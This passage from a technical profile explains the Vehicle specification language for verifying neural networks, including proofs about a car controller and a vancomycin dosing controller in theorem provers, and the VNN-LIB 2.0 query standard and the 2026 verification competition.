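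Someone might retrain the network after verification and leave the old result in place, so Vehicle stores the result with a hash of the network file, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If the fingerprint of the file on disk no longer matches, the check fails, and so does the proof that the car stays on the road. According to the manual page *Verifying a specification*, even renaming the file makes the check fail.

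In the first version, a careless or malicious user could edit the requirement in the generated Agda file, and Vehicle could not detect the change. Agda also has to rely on Vehicle's answer being correct.

Writing the specification once would achieve little if the three outputs meant different things. In *Vehicle*, a paper for the FSCD 2025 conference, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) report Agda proofs that the loss function and the solver queries both match the meaning of the specification. They had no such proof for the export to Agda.

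### The embedding gap

Networks learn best from inputs in a small standard range, so the car's software converts readings between −4 and 4 metres into numbers between 0 and 1. `scale` does this conversion, giving the network the inputs x₀ = (*x* + 4)/8 and x₁ = (*y* + 4)/8. The solver has only x₀, x₁ and the network's output, y₀, so Vehicle has to rewrite ψ in terms of these three variables.

Solving for the original readings gives *x* = 8x₀ − 4 and *y* = 8x₁ − 4. The limits on the readings, −3.25 and 3.25, become 0.75/8 = 0.09375 and 7.25/8 = 0.90625. The expression in ψ becomes

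y₀ + 2(8x₀ − 4) − (8x₁ − 4) = 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ − 4

The correction is too low if this is −1.25 or less, and too high if it is 1.25 or more. Moving the 4 to the other side, and reversing the signs in the second case so that both use ≤, gives the two queries in Daggitt's 2026 slides:

| | Query 1: too low | Query 2: too high |
|---|---|---|
| Current reading | 0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625 | 0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625 |
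| Previous reading | 0.09375 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.90625 | 0.09375 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.90625 |
| Violation | 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75 | −16x₀ + 8x₁ − y₀ ≤ −5.25 |

A reader couldn't tell from these numbers that they describe a car on a road. Daggitt and his co-authors call the difference between the two descriptions the embedding gap. With Vehicle, people read and write only the version in metres. Vehicle also converts results back into metres, so if Marabou found a violation at x₀ = 0.75, Vehicle would report it as a reading of 2 metres.

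The 2022 version of Vehicle could not do this. Its example network took metres directly, and the compiler failed if a specification passed the network anything more complicated than a variable, even *v* + 2. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey describe the general method in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024). If a specification applies a network to *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, for instance, the compiler sets x₀ = *a* + *b* and x₁ = *a* − *b* and solves for *a* = (x₀ + x₁)/2 and *b* = (x₀ − x₁)/2.

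For two inputs this is school algebra, but the standard method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of variables, and even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. The compiler therefore tries to solve for a whole image at once and solves for individual pixels only if that fails. In tests with up to 6,000 inputs, compilation time grew only in proportion to the number of inputs. The compiler turned ten requirements for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding, into 42 queries in about half a second.

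### What Vehicle rejects

Vehicle makes requirements easier to state, but it can't verify anything that the solver behind it cannot. For example, it rejects requirements that mix "for all" and "there exists". Suppose an engineer wants to prove that for every current reading there is some previous reading at which the controller changes nothing. A counterexample would be a current reading for which *every* previous reading causes a change. A solver can only find one input that satisfies some inequalities, but here it would also have to prove, for each candidate, that all of the infinitely many possible previous readings cause a change.

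Marabou also requires linear inequalities, so a specification can't multiply two unknowns. For example, an engineer who wants the correction always to point back towards the centre might write controller(*x*, *y*) · *x* < 0 whenever *x* is not 0. Vehicle rejects this because it multiplies the output by an input. The engineer can write an equivalent linear requirement that the correction is negative when *x* is positive and positive when *x* is negative. The newer compiler accepts some non-linear terms, but few solvers can handle them.

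Some specifications run to more than 300 lines, so it may not be obvious which part caused the problem. Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues (2023), in *Compiling higher-order specifications to SMT solvers*, adapted Vehicle's type checker to find it. The checker goes through the specification again with different typing rules that record whether the solver can handle each expression. If it cannot, Vehicle uses the checker's reasoning to explain to the user which steps led to the problem.

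### The 20,000-node network and the limits of the example

In *Vehicle* (2022), the first paper on the language, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues used a controller with more than 20,000 nodes. They described this as an improvement of three orders of magnitude over earlier proofs about systems with neural networks in interactive theorem provers. Recent work in Rocq, then called Coq, had used networks of 10 or 20 nodes.

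The comparison is a little generous to Vehicle, because the earlier researchers had put the network into the prover and Vehicle leaves it outside. But it does show that the size of the network no longer had to limit the proof about the car. Daggitt and his co-authors also acknowledged that the network was "complete overkill" for such an easy problem, which the formula *y* − 2*x* would solve perfectly.

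Daggitt and Wen Kokke, now at the software company Well-Typed, wrote most of the Vehicle software, with help from Robert Atkey of the University of Strathclyde and Natalia Slusarz of Heriot-Watt. According to the contribution statement in the 2025 paper, the ideas and analysis came from Daggitt, Kokke, Atkey and Komendantskaya, with help from Arnaboldi. Marco Casadio, Ben Coke and Jeonghyeon Lee joined them in writing the tutorial, which the team taught in Paris, Surrey and Seattle in 2023.

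In the 2025 paper, Daggitt and his co-authors call the car "a toy scenario". A real car would also have to reach its destination and avoid obstacles. Its network would compute with rounded numbers of 4 to 32 bits, whereas Vehicle's proofs assume exact real numbers. This mismatch has already caused solvers to give wrong answers, and the co-authors regard it as an open problem.

A larger difficulty for the hopes of 2021 is that Vehicle needs a requirement somebody can write down, which Daggitt and his co-authors say makes it hard to apply to computer vision. "Stay within 3 metres of the centre" is easy to state in numbers, but nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Vehicle therefore cannot yet handle the case of the car that stops for 99% of pedestrians. They propose designing systems so that people can state and prove the critical properties, such as staying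 on the road, and leaving the network free to pursue its other goals within those limits.

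## Western Australia: proofs about whole systems and a standard for solvers

In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Daggitt and ten co-authors, several of whom build rival tools, set out what the field as a whole lacked. They argued that researchers had put most of their effort into better solvers and had neglected the languages in which people say what a network should do. A complete tool, they wrote, would need five features:

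- a specification language with a precisely defined meaning
- a bridge over the embedding gap between metres and scaled numbers
- a bridge over the "implementation gap", between the network a solver analyses and the program that actually runs
- proof certificates, with which a separate program can check a solver's answer
- training that uses the same specification as verification

No tool had all five. Vehicle lacked certificates and did not address the implementation gap. α,β-CROWN, one of the strongest solvers, had none of the five.

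The implementation gap comes largely from rounding. At 32-bit precision, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Computers run many of a network's additions in parallel, so the order of the additions can vary, which can change the result. A solver that assumes exact arithmetic therefore proves something about a slightly different function from the one the computer runs. Other researchers have found inputs that violate properties such solvers had proved, and have built networks with backdoors that the solvers cannot detect.

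The co-authors' ideal was a single dependently typed language for training, running and verifying networks. Its types would prevent anyone from treating rounded numbers as real numbers without a proof that the two behave alike. But the language would have to displace established software such as the training library PyTorch. They thought it more realistic to keep the existing tools and define exactly what passes between them, although they judged that this leaves the implementation gap open. Daggitt's two main results of 2026 follow this more modest plan. One connects Vehicle to more theorem provers, and the other defines the input language for solvers.

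### Keeping Vehicle outside the prover

Researchers who connect an automatic solver to a theorem prover usually build the specification language into the prover, so that one trusted system holds everything. In a paper for the August 2026 meeting of ICFP, a functional programming conference, Daggitt and colleagues explain why they kept Vehicle's language separate. A trained network can have millions of parameters, and PyTorch has about 3,500 kinds of operation. Earlier attempts to put trained networks inside Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra supported only three kinds of operation and still had trouble with the size of networks. The co-authors knew of no prover that could call a training library or put the trained network onto custom hardware. Anything built inside one prover would also be unusable in the others, and machine learning engineers, who might want Vehicle just for training, are unlikely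 to work in a prover.

The drawback is that nobody can reason about the network's internal structure in the prover, though Daggitt and his co-authors say they know of no practical case that needs this.

### Tests and propositions

Vehicle has a single type, `Bool`, for everything that is true or false. Agda and Rocq distinguish between a test, which the computer can run to get an answer, and a proposition, which needs a proof. In this example from the ICFP paper, `f` is a network:

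```
neg : Bool -> Bool
neg b = not b

calc : Real -> Real
calc x = if neg (x <= 0) then 0 else 1

@property
safe = neg (forall x . calc x <= f x)
```

The function `neg` needs two translations. In `calc`, it appears inside an `if`, so the prover must be able to compute the answer, and it can because comparing a number with 0 is a simple test. In `safe`, `neg` applies to a statement about every `x` and about a network the prover cannot inspect. No test inside the prover could settle that statement, so it has to become a proposition.

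Daggitt and his co-authors did not want users to have to mark the difference, which many machine learning engineers have never encountered. Vehicle instead runs its type checker again with `Bool` replaced by an unknown that can stand for either kind. Nothing in `neg` determines which kind it is, so `neg` stays general. The `if` in `calc` requires a test and the `forall` in `safe` requires a proposition, so Vehicle writes out a separate version of `neg` for each. If a user puts a `forall` inside an `if`, these requirements conflict, and Vehicle can report an error instead of generating broken code.

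### Four provers

After this step, most of what remains is to rewrite each expression in the prover's own notation. The line counts in the ICFP paper show how much code each prover needed:

| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tensor library | 192 | 939 | 0 (already had one) | 1,055 |
| Other code in the prover | 204 | 219 | 178 | 684 |
| Code added to Vehicle | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
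| Total | 1,168 | 1,878 | 1,159 | 2,601 |
| Proof can check Vehicle's stored result | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Vehicle's connections to training libraries and solvers take about 64,000 lines, so each new prover needed 2–4% as much code. The last row matters for safety because, in Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, someone could retrain the network after verification and checking the proof again would not reveal the change.

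The team proved the theorem about the car in the crosswind in all four provers. Daggitt had started with Agda because he knew it well, but the paper calls it "severely lacking in library support" for this kind of work. Agda's library has no real numbers, so Vehicle exports them as fractions, which is sound only if the network avoids functions such as tanh. With several provers available, a user can switch to one that already has the necessary mathematics.

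### A controller for vancomycin

The paper's main case study needed such a move. It concerns a device that gives repeated doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic. A network chooses each dose based on the current concentration of the drug in the patient's blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit, however many doses the device gives.

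The car's model moved in steps, but a drug concentration changes continuously. If a patient receives a dose *D*, its contribution to the concentration after time *t* is

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where *V* is the volume of blood, *k*ₐ the rate at which the body absorbs the drug and *k*ₑ the rate at which it eliminates it. The contribution rises to a peak at time *t** = ln(*k*ₐ/*k*ₑ)/(*k*ₐ − *k*ₑ) and then falls towards zero. The total concentration is the sum over all doses so far.

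The condition on the network is that, for every patient in the permitted ranges with current concentration *x*,

x + C(dose, t*) ≤ safe limit

The concentration already in the blood plus the new dose's peak must stay within the limit. In the paper's generated Rocq file, *k*ₐ = 4.5, *k*ₑ = 3.5, *V* = 10 and the limit is 30. With these values, a dose peaks after about 0.25 units of time and adds about 0.0415 times its size to the concentration. If the concentration is already 20, the network may give a dose of at most about 241.

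The Rocq proof is an induction on the number of doses. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit up to the next dose. The device must wait at least *t** between doses, so every earlier dose is past its peak and its contribution can only fall. After the new dose, the earlier doses together contribute at most *x*, and the new one contributes at most its peak. The network's condition guarantees that the sum of these two amounts is within the limit, so the concentration stays within the limit until the following dose.

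This takes about 1,200 lines when written out in full. Much of the work is calculus, because the proof has to establish where the curve peaks and that it falls afterwards. For this it uses MathComp Analysis, a Rocq library with no equivalent in Agda. The peak involves irrational numbers, which the solver, Marabou, cannot handle, so the specification contains rounded bounds on the two exponentials, and a Rocq proof shows that the true values lie between them.

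To show that a network can meet the condition, the team used Vehicle to train one with hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes, and Marabou verified it. Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities, so the team had to make some changes to the specification. In the generated file, when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the network must give a dose above 0 but below 0.001. When the concentration is exactly 30, any such dose takes it over the limit, by up to about 0.00004. That would not matter to a patient, but the theorem allows no excess. The paper mentions the changes but does not discuss this mismatch.

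Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe forever. Samuel Teuber, a co-author, had earlier obtained guarantees without a time limit for other systems, but he had combined the solver's part of the proof with the part written by people by hand.

It is still far from a medical device. The model treats the body as a single well-mixed container of blood, and the training data were simulated. The network receives the exact concentration, whereas the car's sensor had an error. The Rocq argument works for any positive, unequal *k*ₐ and *k*ₑ, but the solver checks one choice of values at a time, so it must be run again for a patient with different rates. The theorem rules out only overdoses, so a device that gave almost no drug would satisfy it.

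Alistair Sirman, Alessandro Bruni and Ekaterina Komendantskaya did the medical case study. Bruni and Josh Smart wrote the Rocq tensor library, which has since become part of Rocq's Mathematical Components library. Sirman, Bruni and Smart built the export to Rocq, Teuber built the one to Isabelle/HOL, and Grant Passmore built the one to Imandra. Daggitt designed the type system and the Agda export, and he and Komendantskaya conceived the overall work together.

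### What the prover has to trust

A theorem prover's results are convincing because a small core program checks every step. Here, the core accepts the network's property without checking it. If Vehicle mistranslates the specification or the solver makes a mistake, the prover will accept a false theorem.

Daggitt and his co-authors accept that this is a drawback of their design, but argue that a mismatch in meaning is unlikely because Vehicle's language is deliberately tiny compared with a prover's logic and Vehicle simplifies each specification further before exporting it. That is a reasonable answer about Vehicle, but it does not cover the solver, which is a large program built for speed. The field takes solver errors seriously, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition awards 10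 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and two of its benchmarks exist to catch faulty solvers, one of them by hiding counterexamples that are hard to find.

The co-authors propose certificates as the remedy. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that input, but when a solver reports that none exists, it has to supply a proof that a simpler program can check. Marabou can already produce such proofs, and a group that includes Komendantskaya and Passmore has built a checker in Imandra and proved it correct. The checker uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower. Vehicle does not yet use these proofs or the checker, but the Isabelle/HOL export states the network's property as an assumption of a self-contained theory, so a user could later replace the assumption with a checked proof and keep every theorem that depends on it.

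Certificates would also make it less important who wrote the solver. A team at Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it took second place in the 2026 competition.

### Other approaches

Reachability tools such as CORA need only a model of the system, whereas the vancomycin proof needed a person to find the right condition on the network and write the induction. But according to the ICFP paper, reachability tools rarely get beyond a few hundred time steps. The two approaches have not been compared on the same problems, because the benchmarks from the reachability tools' competition need non-linear requirements, and the solvers that handle those could not yet read the format Vehicle needs.

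CAISAR, developed at France's atomic energy commission, is closer to Vehicle, as it also has a high-level specification language. It works with many more solvers than Vehicle, can combine several on one problem and accounts for floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers computers use. However, it lacks dependent types, so type checking cannot catch a mismatch between the sizes of two tensors. It also cannot export to theorem provers, so it verifies only the network and not the system around it.

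### VNN-LIB 2.0

The number of solvers Vehicle can use depends largely on VNN-LIB, the common format for queries. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) identifies four faults in version 1.0 of the format. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so solvers accepted incompatible variants. It could describe only one network with one input and one output. It could not specify which kind of numbers a query was about. It also had no semantics, an exact mathematical definition of what a query means, so nobody could prove that a solver had answered one correctly.

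People had worked around the second limitation by altering the networks. In one competition benchmark, for a controller that steers aircraft along a taxiway, the allowed output depends on the input. The format could not express this, so the benchmark's designers added connections that copied the inputs into the output, which meant that solvers verified a network nobody would deploy.

Suppose an engineer wants to check that the vancomycin network never gives a larger dose just because the concentration is higher. This compares two runs of one network. In version 2.0 the query could look like this, leaving out the version number and the limits on the inputs:

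```
(declare-network dose
  (declare-input  X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network dose2
  (equal-to dose)
  (declare-input  V real [5])
  (declare-output W real [1]))

(assert (< X[0] V[0]))
(assert (and (== X[1] V[1]) (== X[2] V[2])
             (== X[3] V[3]) (== X[4] V[4])))
(assert (< Y[0] W[0]))
```

The solver looks for two patients who are alike except that the second has a higher concentration and still gets a larger dose. The `equal-to` line specifies that both names refer to the same file, so the solver can reuse what it works out about one copy for the other.

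**Network theories.** The semantics of VNN-LIB were the hardest part, because a query refers to a network in a separate file. These files usually use the ONNX format, which has no formal semantics. The ONNX documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence without a formula. ONNX also keeps changing, and nobody wants to rewrite VNN-LIB for every release.

Roy and her co-authors solve this by listing the minimum information VNN-LIB needs about any model format, including its number types, how it represents tensors and models, how to refer to a model's outputs and which mathematical function each model computes. They call this information a network theory, and define all of VNN-LIB in terms of an unspecified one. When ONNX changes, only its network theory has to change. The Agda standard library uses the same technique when a module takes the law of excluded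 middle as a parameter.

This separates the two standards cleanly, but a VNN-LIB query has an exact meaning only relative to a definition of ONNX, which does not yet exist. A working group began writing semantics for part of ONNX in 2024 and has announced no release date.

**Number types.** Every variable in version 2.0 has a type. With a type such as `float32`, the solver must reason about the rounded numbers that the network uses. Many solvers assume exact numbers, and Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude them, so the type `real` explicitly allows a solver to ignore rounding. Whoever writes the query then accepts that the answer may be wrong for the running program. The implementation gap remains, but a reader can now tell from the query whether the answer covers it.

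The competition's organisers had to deal with the same gap in 2026. Under earlier rules, two solvers could give opposite answers and both be right, because a counterexample counted even if it only violated the property within a small tolerance. Now the organisers run the network on the proposed input themselves. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the solver keeps its points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against a solver that proved the property.

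Roy and Daggitt also formalised the whole standard in Agda, using only Agda's standard library. This checks that the definitions fit together and gives others a starting point for proving that a solver, or a translator such as Vehicle, handles queries correctly. Nobody has published such a proof based on it. Allen Antony, who like Roy works at the University of Western Australia, wrote the C++ and Python software for reading queries, and Andrea Gimelli of the University of Genoa worked on the syntax.

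### Adoption

VNN-COMP adopted the new version in 2026, the year it was released. All 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both versions, and four of the six in the extended track came only in version 2.0. Solvers have been slower to adopt it. Ladner and colleagues report that the solvers handled most of the new queries and used version 1.0 when a query contained something they did not recognise. PyRAT, which came third, added support for several networks in one query. Agate, a new entrant, read the new format but could not yet handle strict inequalities, and SobolBox accepted only the old format. The organisers aim to drop version 1.0 next year.

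This matters for Vehicle because all its published proofs rely on Marabou, which did not enter in 2026. In a June 2026 talk, Daggitt showed Vehicle producing VNN-LIB 2.0 queries, which should eventually let it use any solver that reads them.

In the same talk he said Vehicle had 22 contributors from seven universities. He said that Imandra, the company behind the prover, and a Cambridge research division of the oil services company Schlumberger used it, and that the University of Edinburgh taught with it. Under "real world uses" he listed a network intrusion detector, a drone controller and a drug-delivery system, without further detail. Imandra's Passmore is a co-author of the ICFP paper, and the drug-delivery system appears to be the vancomycin study, which used simulated data. Schlumberger's use is therefore the clearest sign of outside interest, though Daggitt did not say what the company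 does with Vehicle. He ended by asking for more real-world problems.

### Public statements on AI

Since moving to Perth, Daggitt has described the work in terms of correctness. In the abstract of a May 2025 talk, *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, 2025), he calls the past decade's progress in verifying small and medium-sized networks "impressive", but adds that the methods have been harder to use in practice than people expected because the solvers are difficult to combine with other reasoning tools. By "AI agents" he means networks that act in an environment, as the car's controller does. On his University of Western Australia profile, he invites enquiries about neural networks "whose correctness is important to you". Neither text discusses AI risk, alignment or regulation.
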